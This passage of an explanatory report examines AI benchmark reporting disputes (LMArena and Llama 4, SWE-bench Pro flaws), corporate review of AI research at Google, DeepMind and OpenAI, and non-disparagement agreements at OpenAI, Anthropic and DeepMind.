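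The size of the advantage is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues gave two estimates from a simulation, about 50 points for 20 versions in their main text and about 100 points for only ten in a summary box. LMArena replied that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied, and had nothing to do with its real data. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. If they differ, selection also finds a better model, which LMArena considered a benefit to both developers and users.

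This defence doesn't fit Llama 4, because the public did not get the high-scoring version. After the paper appeared, LMArena wrote in a post quoted by Willison, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly," but its leaderboard had shown an exception earlier that month. However, Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so their count of 27 doesn't establish that Meta picked the experimental version because it had scored best. Part of that version's success must also have come from its style.

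The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers had known about the option. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had capacity for. It acknowledged its work with Meta, writing, "We helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4," according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that they began the study after finding that the site showed their model less often than they expected. LMArena had its reputation to protect and was becoming a company with investors.

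Private testing also gives developers more of the questions that visitors ask. To measure the effect of training on this data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. As the share of LMArena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Meta model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that another AI model, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers. The experiment therefore can't predict a gain on the live leaderboard, but it shows how a developer could improve a model's results on this kind of question without making the model better in general.

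LMArena accepted some of the criticism. When a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes. New votes correct a lucky score because luck in the first round doesn't carry over. But Willison objected that developers could still leave the discarded versions' scores unpublished, which would hide useful information about how well they were doing.

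### Yann LeCun's account

In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that its developers had raised their scores by choosing "different models for different benchmarks". He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

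LeCun's remarks don't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can choose a different version for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions. Outsiders had known since April 2025 that Meta used a separate version on LMArena. LeCun, a senior figure, called this fudging, and his plural "benchmarks" suggests that the practice extended beyond one leaderboard. He did not name the other benchmarks in the remarks that Slashdot quoted.

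His departure helps explain why he spoke, since he no longer had to fear for his job at Meta. Smith (2025) reported that he had told colleagues in November 2025 that he planned to leave and found a startup. He did not lead the Llama 4 team, however, and may have heard about its choices from others. He also had reasons to be critical. Small (2026) reported that he considered large language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence and called Alexandr Wang, the new AI chief who had become his manager, "young" and "inexperienced". But the quarrel with Wang is a weak reason to doubt him on this point. Wang arrived after the Llama 4 release, and an admission that the earlier team had fudged its results makes Zuckerberg's decision to replace its leadership look more reasonable.

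Some later reports describe an admission by Meta. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, wrote that Meta "later admitted" using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores, but he cited no statement. In April 2025, Meta acknowledged that the version on LMArena was experimental and that it routinely tried many variants. The broader claim, that it used such versions to raise its benchmark scores, relies on what LeCun said.

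### Benchmark reporting in 2026

The episode had a lasting effect on Meta's credibility. When the company released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Kahn reminded readers of Llama 4 and added that the new scores still had to hold up in independent tests. Meta published some results that put the model behind competitors, including a score of 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta also acknowledged weaknesses in coding and in long autonomous tasks.

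Outside organisations can check whether a developer has reported a score accurately. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes how the center reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. But an accurate score can still mislead if the benchmark is flawed, and SWE-bench Pro turned out to have serious flaws.

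In February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark. In each task, a model must change a piece of software, and automatic tests check the result. The best models' success rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks and, on 8 July, withdrew its recommendation.

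OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these repeatedly, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the total. A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each suspicious task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Some tests demanded details that the instructions had left out, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

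The flaws could therefore make a model's score too low or too high. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6%, so a score of 80.3% would have to include at least 7.7 percentage points from broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum would be 14.4 points. These calculations use OpenAI's figures, but OpenAI did not publish them itself.

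OpenAI's correction was unusually open. The company retracted its own advice after less than five months, published two differing counts and described how it had reached them. It also had less to lose than Meta did in April 2025, because it was admitting a mistaken recommendation and another company had written the faulty tasks. Scale AI had built the benchmark, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* noted, and Meta, OpenAI's competitor, had bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025.

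## Research review at Google and OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed the flaws in SWE-bench Pro because it wanted to correct its own advice. Researchers have a harder time publicizing findings that are unwelcome to their employer, since AI companies generally require staff to get approval before publishing a paper. Google's use of this power led to a public dispute in 2020, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, have made similar complaints since.

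### How publication review works

University researchers can usually submit a paper to a conference once its authors agree it is ready, and other scientists then peer-review it. At an AI company, colleagues and managers first check the paper for mistakes and trade secrets. Lawyers may look for statements that could hurt the company in court, and communications staff may look for ones that could embarrass it. At DeepMind, authors often have to convince several people that a paper is worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* also describes an internal council that evaluates the laboratory's research, co-chaired by the chief operating officer and the vice-president for responsibility.

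Company reviewers can ask for changes, delay a paper, refuse permission to publish it or tell employees to take their names off it. They can also discourage a project before it starts. Even a short delay can make a paper miss a conference deadline, and it may then have to wait months for the next suitable conference. Outsiders rarely notice any of this, because they don't hear of refused papers and can't tell a changed paper from any other. The conference's peer reviewers see only the submitted version, so they don't know what the company removed.

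Outsiders may well accept a company's secrecy when a paper would reveal a method that competitors would copy or knowledge that would help someone cause harm. If the missing material would have taught neither a competitor nor an attacker anything useful, the company must have had another reason for withholding it, such as doubts about the paper's quality, fear of a lawsuit or a wish to protect its reputation.

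### The Stochastic Parrots dispute

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. With Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and other co-authors, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about the risks of building ever larger language models. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together according to how words tend to combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean.

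"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes several arguments about the risks of large language models. Training them uses a lot of energy, and the communities that climate change harms most are the least likely to benefit from the models. Text from the web over-represents the people who write most online, so a model trained on it learns their prejudices. Filtering doesn't reliably solve this, because a filter that discards pages containing sexual words can also discard what gay and transgender people write about themselves. Developers also collect more text than anyone can document or check. Readers tend to assume that fluent text has a mind behind it, which makes a model's errors persuasive and helps anyone who wants to mass-produce propaganda. The paper recommends spending more on selecting and documenting data, and weighing the risks before building a larger model.

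Google asked the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the conference's deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He also objected that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them, according to a Reuters report republished by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

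Gebru asked who had objected and on what grounds. She wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google refused and told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says Google fired her for questioning its order, while Google says she resigned. The two sides largely agree on the sequence of events but disagree about whether a conditional offer to leave is a resignation. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google rejected her conditions and chose the date, so her departure was closer to a dismissal than a resignation.

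Dean's objection to the content was scientific. A survey of risks that ignores work on reducing them is incomplete, and a reviewer could reasonably ask for the missing references. But Google's request to remove its employees from the list of authors didn't address that objection, because it would leave the text unchanged and only distance the company from the paper. Secrecy doesn't explain the request either, since the paper relied mainly on published research. The conference accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021 with one author listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

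Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports said she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google's stated reason was data security, so her dismissal is weaker evidence about publication review than Gebru's departure. But it did remove an employee who had publicly criticised the review two months earlier.

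### The "sensitive topics" review

Mitchell made that criticism in the Reuters report of 23 December 2020. Reuters found that Google had added a further round of review that year for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis, sentiment analysis, or categorising people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included China, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles, content recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services. Three employees said the policy began in June. Reuters could not establish whether the Stochastic Parrots paper had gone through this review.

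Google wrote on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Protecting the company's reputation was therefore one of the policy's written purposes. Google already reviewed papers for trade secrets, so the new review mainly had other purposes.

Reuters described changes to three papers. The first, "What are you optimizing for?", was about recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google's products. The draft had included concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. Reuters found that the published version instead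 says the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It also doesn't credit Google's researchers, and Reuters could not determine why.

It is well known that recommendations can spread disinformation, so rewriting that concern as a benefit protects only the company's reputation. A reference to YouTube, by contrast, might conceivably have revealed something about how it works. This case is the clearest of the three because Reuters saw the draft and heard the manager's instruction read aloud.

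In the second paper, on AI for understanding a foreign language, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to. Anyone who speaks two languages can find such mistakes, so a competitor would have gained little from the original wording. The evidence is weaker here because Reuters relied on one source. The published version still mentions Google Translate and describes a step to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so an attentive reader could guess that some translations were inaccurate.

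Google showed more respect for the science in the third case. Researchers had found that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Their draft explained how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the researchers removed the discussion of legal risks and Google published the paper. Google also publicised the finding in a post by Nicholas Carlini on its AI blog. *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues, 2021) summarises the post.

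Google cut the paper's legal discussion but published the method for extracting training data, so it was not trying to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. Its lawyers' concern was understandable, because a plaintiff could quote the company's researchers in court, and computer scientists can get the law wrong. But the cut made the paper less useful to people whose data was used in training. They could learn from it that a model might reveal their data, but not that this might be illegal.

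Mitchell told Reuters that blocking appropriate research on grounds other than high-quality peer review becomes "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the report. Earlier that month, Dean had said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, and that the company was improving its review because too many checks can become cumbersome. Google was therefore still allowing research on the subject, but its reviewers influenced what some of the papers said.

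Google announced changes on the day it dismissed Mitchell. CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits* reported on a memo in which Dean promised that human resources staff would review sensitive departures, that Google would more than double its employee-retention staff, and that diversity would count in the performance evaluations of executives at vice-president level and above. On research, according to a recording heard by Reuters, executives told a staff meeting that they were trying out a questionnaire to identify risky projects and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Neither promise gave authors a right to publish over a reviewer's objection.

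These events happened about two years before ChatGPT's release, and Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023. The later complaints are about newer rules in a far more competitive market.

### DeepMind's rules since 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish AI research (carried by Ars Technica as *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research*, 2025). Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

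The embargo fits the commercial reason well. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, including those OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher told the newspaper. A company that has paid for such a discovery and watched a competitor profit from it has an obvious reason to wait before publishing. An embargo only delays a finding, but other developers still lose something by the delay. The head of the European startup Iris.ai warned that the rules would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

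More troublingly, three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers with innovations that competitors could exploit and papers that made Gemini, Google's family of language models, look bad compared with others. Trade secrecy covers the first kind but rarely the second. Competitors can test any Gemini model that Google has released, so they would learn little new from a paper reporting that it did worse than another model. Such a paper could still reveal an internal testing method, but the authors could omit the method and keep the result.

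According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Gemini's image can't be the motive, since the work would have made a competitor look bad. The Financial Times reported a worry that one such paper, on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, would look hostile. Keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading would be a better reason, but it justifies only a delay until OpenAI has fixed the weakness. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the lab doesn't block papers on security flaws and gives the affected company time to fix them before publication.

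DeepMind officially replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. This is compatible with most of what the researchers described, because a laboratory can publish many papers a year and still be slower to approve unflattering ones.

### OpenAI's economic research

At OpenAI, people who study AI's effects on society made similar complaints. Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised the company on preparing for very capable AI, left in October 2024. In his farewell post he wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. Both his acceptance of some limits and his work on the rules give his complaint some weight. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving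 its staff to other teams. The team's economic researchers went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist.

Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025. Sources told Wired, for a report late that year, that he wrote in an internal farewell message that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites the same sources. At least one other member of the team had left in recent months. Wired's sources also said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's potential harm to the economy.

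OpenAI answered that it had hired a chief economist and expanded its economic research to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* summarises the position of Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who urged OpenAI to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. Staff could take this to mean that a company that causes a problem should perhaps publish a remedy along with the bad news, which would make the research more useful. They could also take it to mean that researchers must have a remedy before they can describe a problem. In that case, they would take longest to report the most serious problems, because those are the hardest to solve.

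Wired's sources described a reluctance at OpenAI to publish bad economic news. The need to protect commercial secrets doesn't explain why this reluctance applied to bad news in particular. OpenAI's records of how people use ChatGPT are commercially valuable, but a paper based on them could help competitors whether its economic news was good or bad. Doubts about quality are a better defence, because forecasts of job losses are uncertain and journalists may treat one from OpenAI as more authoritative than it is. However, the same caution should then apply to forecasts of higher productivity.

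The evidence against OpenAI is weaker than the evidence Reuters had against Google, because Reuters could compare drafts with published papers. Cunningham described a conflict of purpose at OpenAI, and the other sources described a general reluctance. Outsiders have more trouble checking such claims, and a company can more easily answer them with a statement about its expanded research.

### The move of Google's responsibility team

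A company can also influence what its researchers find by changing whom they report to and which models they can examine. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Drecksler's summary of the report, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The move was due in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation. Earlier in August, Google had changed the role of DeepMind's chief and promoted its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, to senior vice-president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026).

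Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds a concern that the team would be less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

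Google had used a similar argument for the opposite move. In 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both arguments can be sound, since a team that works closely with one laboratory may have less influence over the rest of the company. But in 2026 the staff worried about losing access, which was the advantage Google had advertised two years before.

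The concern about independence is harder to judge. Staff weren't independent inside DeepMind either, since they also reported to people who wanted to release models. A place in global affairs doesn't prevent a team from doing a lot of work. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* describes the Responsible Innovation team, which belonged to that division and carried out more than 500 reviews of Google's projects in a year before the company restructured it. The new danger is that people who test for biological risks will share a chain of command with people who assure governments that Google's models are safe. For now this is a worry about incentives, because no one has reported that Google suppressed or altered one of the team's findings.

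### What silence can tell a reader

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or to have a serious flaw, and its developer studies it once. The study finds a flaw 80% of the time if there is one, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time if there isn't. If the developer publishes every result, a lack of bad findings is evidence that the model is safe. A flawed model produces no bad finding 20% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, so the chance that a model without bad findings is flawed is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%.

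Now suppose that the developer withholds a share s of its unfavourable results. A reader who sees no bad finding can't tell whether the study found nothing or the company kept the result to itself. The chance of a flaw becomes:

P(flaw, given no published bad finding) = (0.2 + 0.8s) / (1.1 + 0.9s)

| Share of bad results withheld | Chance of a flaw when no bad result appears |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
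| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 75% | 45% |
| 100% | 50% |

If the developer withholds every unfavourable finding, readers learn nothing from its silence. Withholding only some of them still makes silence less reassuring. A reader who wrongly believes that the developer publishes everything will be too confident that there is no flaw. With the invented numbers used here, if the developer withholds half of its unfavourable findings, that reader will put the chance of a flaw at 18% when it is 39%.

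A published bad finding is as informative as before, and in this example it raises the chance of a flaw to 89%, whatever share of the others the developer withholds. Research that companies publish against their own interest is therefore valuable, including the paper on personal data that Google released after cutting its legal discussion. But that doesn't mean the company's unpublished results are favourable. Real filters may also be stricter with the worst findings, because those do the most damage to a company's reputation.

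Changing a paper can mislead readers more than withholding it. If Google had refused to publish the paper on recommender systems, readers would have missed a warning. Instead, its authors rewrote the concerns, and readers received a reassuring sentence from a paper that had gone through company review, with no way of knowing that the draft had been more critical.

Companies could announce a safety study before it starts and later report whether the result was unfavourable, while withholding the method to protect trade secrets. The public could then learn more from a company's silence about a study it had announced. Without this practice, the public depends on outside evaluators, whose agreements may limit what they can report, and on departing researchers, whom OpenAI for years asked to sign agreements restricting what they could say afterwards.

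## Non-disparagement contracts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left within days of GPT-4o's launch. Sutskever posted a courteous farewell. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and other former employees said almost nothing. On 17 May the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that one reason for the silence was that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret.

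### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI called the document a general release. In an ordinary release, a departing employee gives up the right to sue over the job, often in return for severance pay. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes several promises that OpenAI's version added.

The employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. The clause had no end date and, as written, covered even accurate criticism, such as a remark that OpenAI had cut a safety test short.

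The employee also agreed to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". According to Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Former employees who declined to talk about OpenAI couldn't explain why, and current staff couldn't learn from departed colleagues what they would have to sign when they left. Anyone who broke these promises became liable for all damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit.

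The strongest pressure to sign came from the threat of losing equity. Vox later obtained a separation letter under which people with vested units had to sign within 60 days to keep them. Signing only let employees keep what they had already earned, whereas in most contracts each side gains something new. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

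OpenAI also gave employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, and company representatives resisted when employees asked for another week or two to consult a lawyer. After one person refused the first version and sought legal advice, OpenAI sent documents with a different threat, that anyone who did not sign would be excluded from future tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their shares. OpenAI was not listed on a stock market, so a person excluded from every tender offer might own shares worth millions of dollars and never be able to sell them.

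Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities, left without signing the non-disparagement agreement. He said publicly that this meant giving up what would probably have become a huge sum. Anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI and speak freely had to be prepared to lose their equity.

On 18 May Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision allowing this should not have been in any document, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

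Four days later Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president responsible for personnel, had both signed a separation letter containing the threat. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman's signature was on the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023. Under these papers, former employees who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested units, and OpenAI had absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

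Altman and Kwon may not have read every page they signed, since executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. But if they did not know, both overlooked a threat to their employees' main form of pay. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction. Altman's other claim, that the company never took back any equity, has held up better. Kokotajlo described what he thought he was giving up when he left, and OpenAI says it cancelled nobody's units, including those of people who refused to sign.

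Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. OpenAI released them from their promise not to criticise it, unless it had made the same promise to them, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

### How an unenforced clause silences people

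Former employees who considered criticising OpenAI had to weigh what a remark might achieve against the risk to their equity. In an invented example, a former employee has savings of $2.5 million, of which $2 million is vested equity, and thinks that giving one critical interview carries a 2% chance of losing all of the equity. The expected loss is:

0.02 × $2,000,000 = $40,000

Few people would pay $40,000 to give an interview, particularly when most of the benefit goes to strangers. The figure also understates the deterrent, because losing four-fifths of one's savings is a catastrophe and people will pay extra to avoid one. Economists often model this by assuming that every halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. The most the former employee would pay to remove the risk, x, then satisfies:

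ln(2,500,000 − x) = 0.98 ln(2,500,000) + 0.02 ln(500,000)

The solution is about $79,000, nearly twice the expected loss.

| Chance of losing the equity | Expected loss | Most the person would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 2% | $40,000 | $79,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $372,000 |

Former employees had no good way to estimate how likely OpenAI was to enforce the agreement, partly because the secrecy clause prevented them from finding out whether anyone else had broken it and kept their units. The threat did OpenAI almost no harm while it stayed secret, but suing a safety researcher would have exposed the agreement and embarrassed the company. OpenAI therefore had good reason to make the threat and never carry it out.

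A court may not have enforced the agreement anyway. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that contract law generally doesn't let one side impose new terms on the other without giving something in return. Employees had agreed in advance to sign a general release, and people don't normally understand that phrase to include a lifelong ban on criticism. The writer had not seen the contracts and relied on press reports. Even if the argument was right, a former employee would have had to pay lawyers and wait for a judge to agree.

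Lioness is a company that helps workers take their stories to the press. Its founders wrote in Fortune in 2023, before the OpenAI affair, that signed severance agreements with non-disparagement clauses significantly deterred workers from speaking honestly.

Some people who signed OpenAI's agreement felt little pressure from it. Beth Barnes, who later worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, commented on the LessWrong post that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought signing had probably influenced her a little, because she wanted AI companies to trust her with confidential information. By then she had sold her OpenAI equity, so she no longer risked losing it.

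Barnes thought other forces did more to keep researchers quiet. Confidentiality agreements cover anything a person observed inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public facts. Companies can also be less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues. Many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, suggested that some people may have felt quite constrained while others never noticed the clause.

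### The attempt to count who was bound

The LessWrong post took its title from the "warrant canary", a sentence some internet companies publish stating that the government has never made them hand over customers' data. If the government later makes such a demand and forbids them to mention it, they can delete the sentence, and attentive readers will infer the demand. The post asked former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company to say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more noticeable.

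It compiled an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five had publicly reported being released. Its main concern was that the list included people who now tested AI models or advised governments on them, some in senior positions at the American and British AI safety institutes. An official who has promised not to criticise one developer has a conflict of interest, and OpenAI's secrecy clause would have prevented the official from declaring it.

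Several people on the list replied that they had never signed, and the authors removed their names. Hilton disagreed with the authors about a separate promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others. The authors thought it forbade almost anything that might harm the business, while he thought it was meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. They added his objection to the post and acknowledged that he might be right.

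OpenAI may have released more people than the five who reported it publicly. Piper wrote in the comments that about half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the change all later told her OpenAI had released them. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not been released, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive an email but could get a release by asking.

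One of these earlier employees said they had not announced their release at once because OpenAI's email had freed them from the promise not to criticise the company, but apparently not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. They wrote back for permission to mention the agreement, and OpenAI gave it. In some emails OpenAI released people from specific provisions, while in others it said that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change.

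### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Neel Nanda confirmed that he had signed one when he left the company in mid-2022 after six months there. He received cash in return and had no equity to lose. He wrote that, in hindsight, he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered declining the money.

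Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded in mid-2024 that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He acknowledged that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's reversal. He said everyone who had signed was now free to say so, though Anthropic would still honour its existing obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

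Someone who is allowed to reveal an agreement is still bound by it. Nanda asked Anthropic for a release, and it freed him from both the promise not to criticise and the promise of secrecy. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises an essay by a critic who accused the co-founder of lying when he suggested that some agreements had been ambiguous about secrecy. The critic cited former employees who said that the terms were explicit and that Anthropic had rejected at least one attempt to resist them. Nanda's account confirms that his own agreement was secret, but it can't show how clearly Anthropic had worded the others.

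A person who refused Anthropic's terms would lose a payment they had not yet received, which is much easier to give up than several years' earnings. The two companies' agreements had a similar effect on the public, since readers who don't know that someone has sold their right to criticise may mistake that person's silence for approval.

### The Right to Warn letter and the securities complaint

Even a complete release from non-disparagement would have left confidentiality agreements in force. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", saying that such agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

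- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to let current and former staff raise concerns about risk publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

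OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand. The fourth was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, objected that it would let staff disclose confidential information at their own discretion, and that the disclosures could themselves be dangerous. For example, proof that a model's safeguards are weak can help attackers get past them. Employees can also be wrong about a risk, and they can't take back confidential information once it is public.

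The signatories had tried to limit this danger by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once a company had one. This leaves open who decides whether the process is adequate or has failed. If each employee decides, Achiam's objection still applies, while a company that decides for itself can block any warning it dislikes. An independent organisation with the expertise to assess a technical secret and the authority to receive it would be a better judge than either, which makes the second demand the most useful of the four.

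Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The complaint is fair, because readers can't assess a risk that nobody describes. But people who say confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing a risk can't be expected to give details as proof. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell a signatory with serious evidence from one with only a general unease.

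In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the government pays to some whistleblowers. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Removing those terms didn't address the complaint about consent, because a person can be free to criticise a company in public and still lack permission to give its documents to a regulator.

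### DeepMind's lifetime clause

In October 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London found that some of their contracts also banned criticism for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had resigned early that month over Google's military work. On 21 October he posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch said he had raised the problem in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

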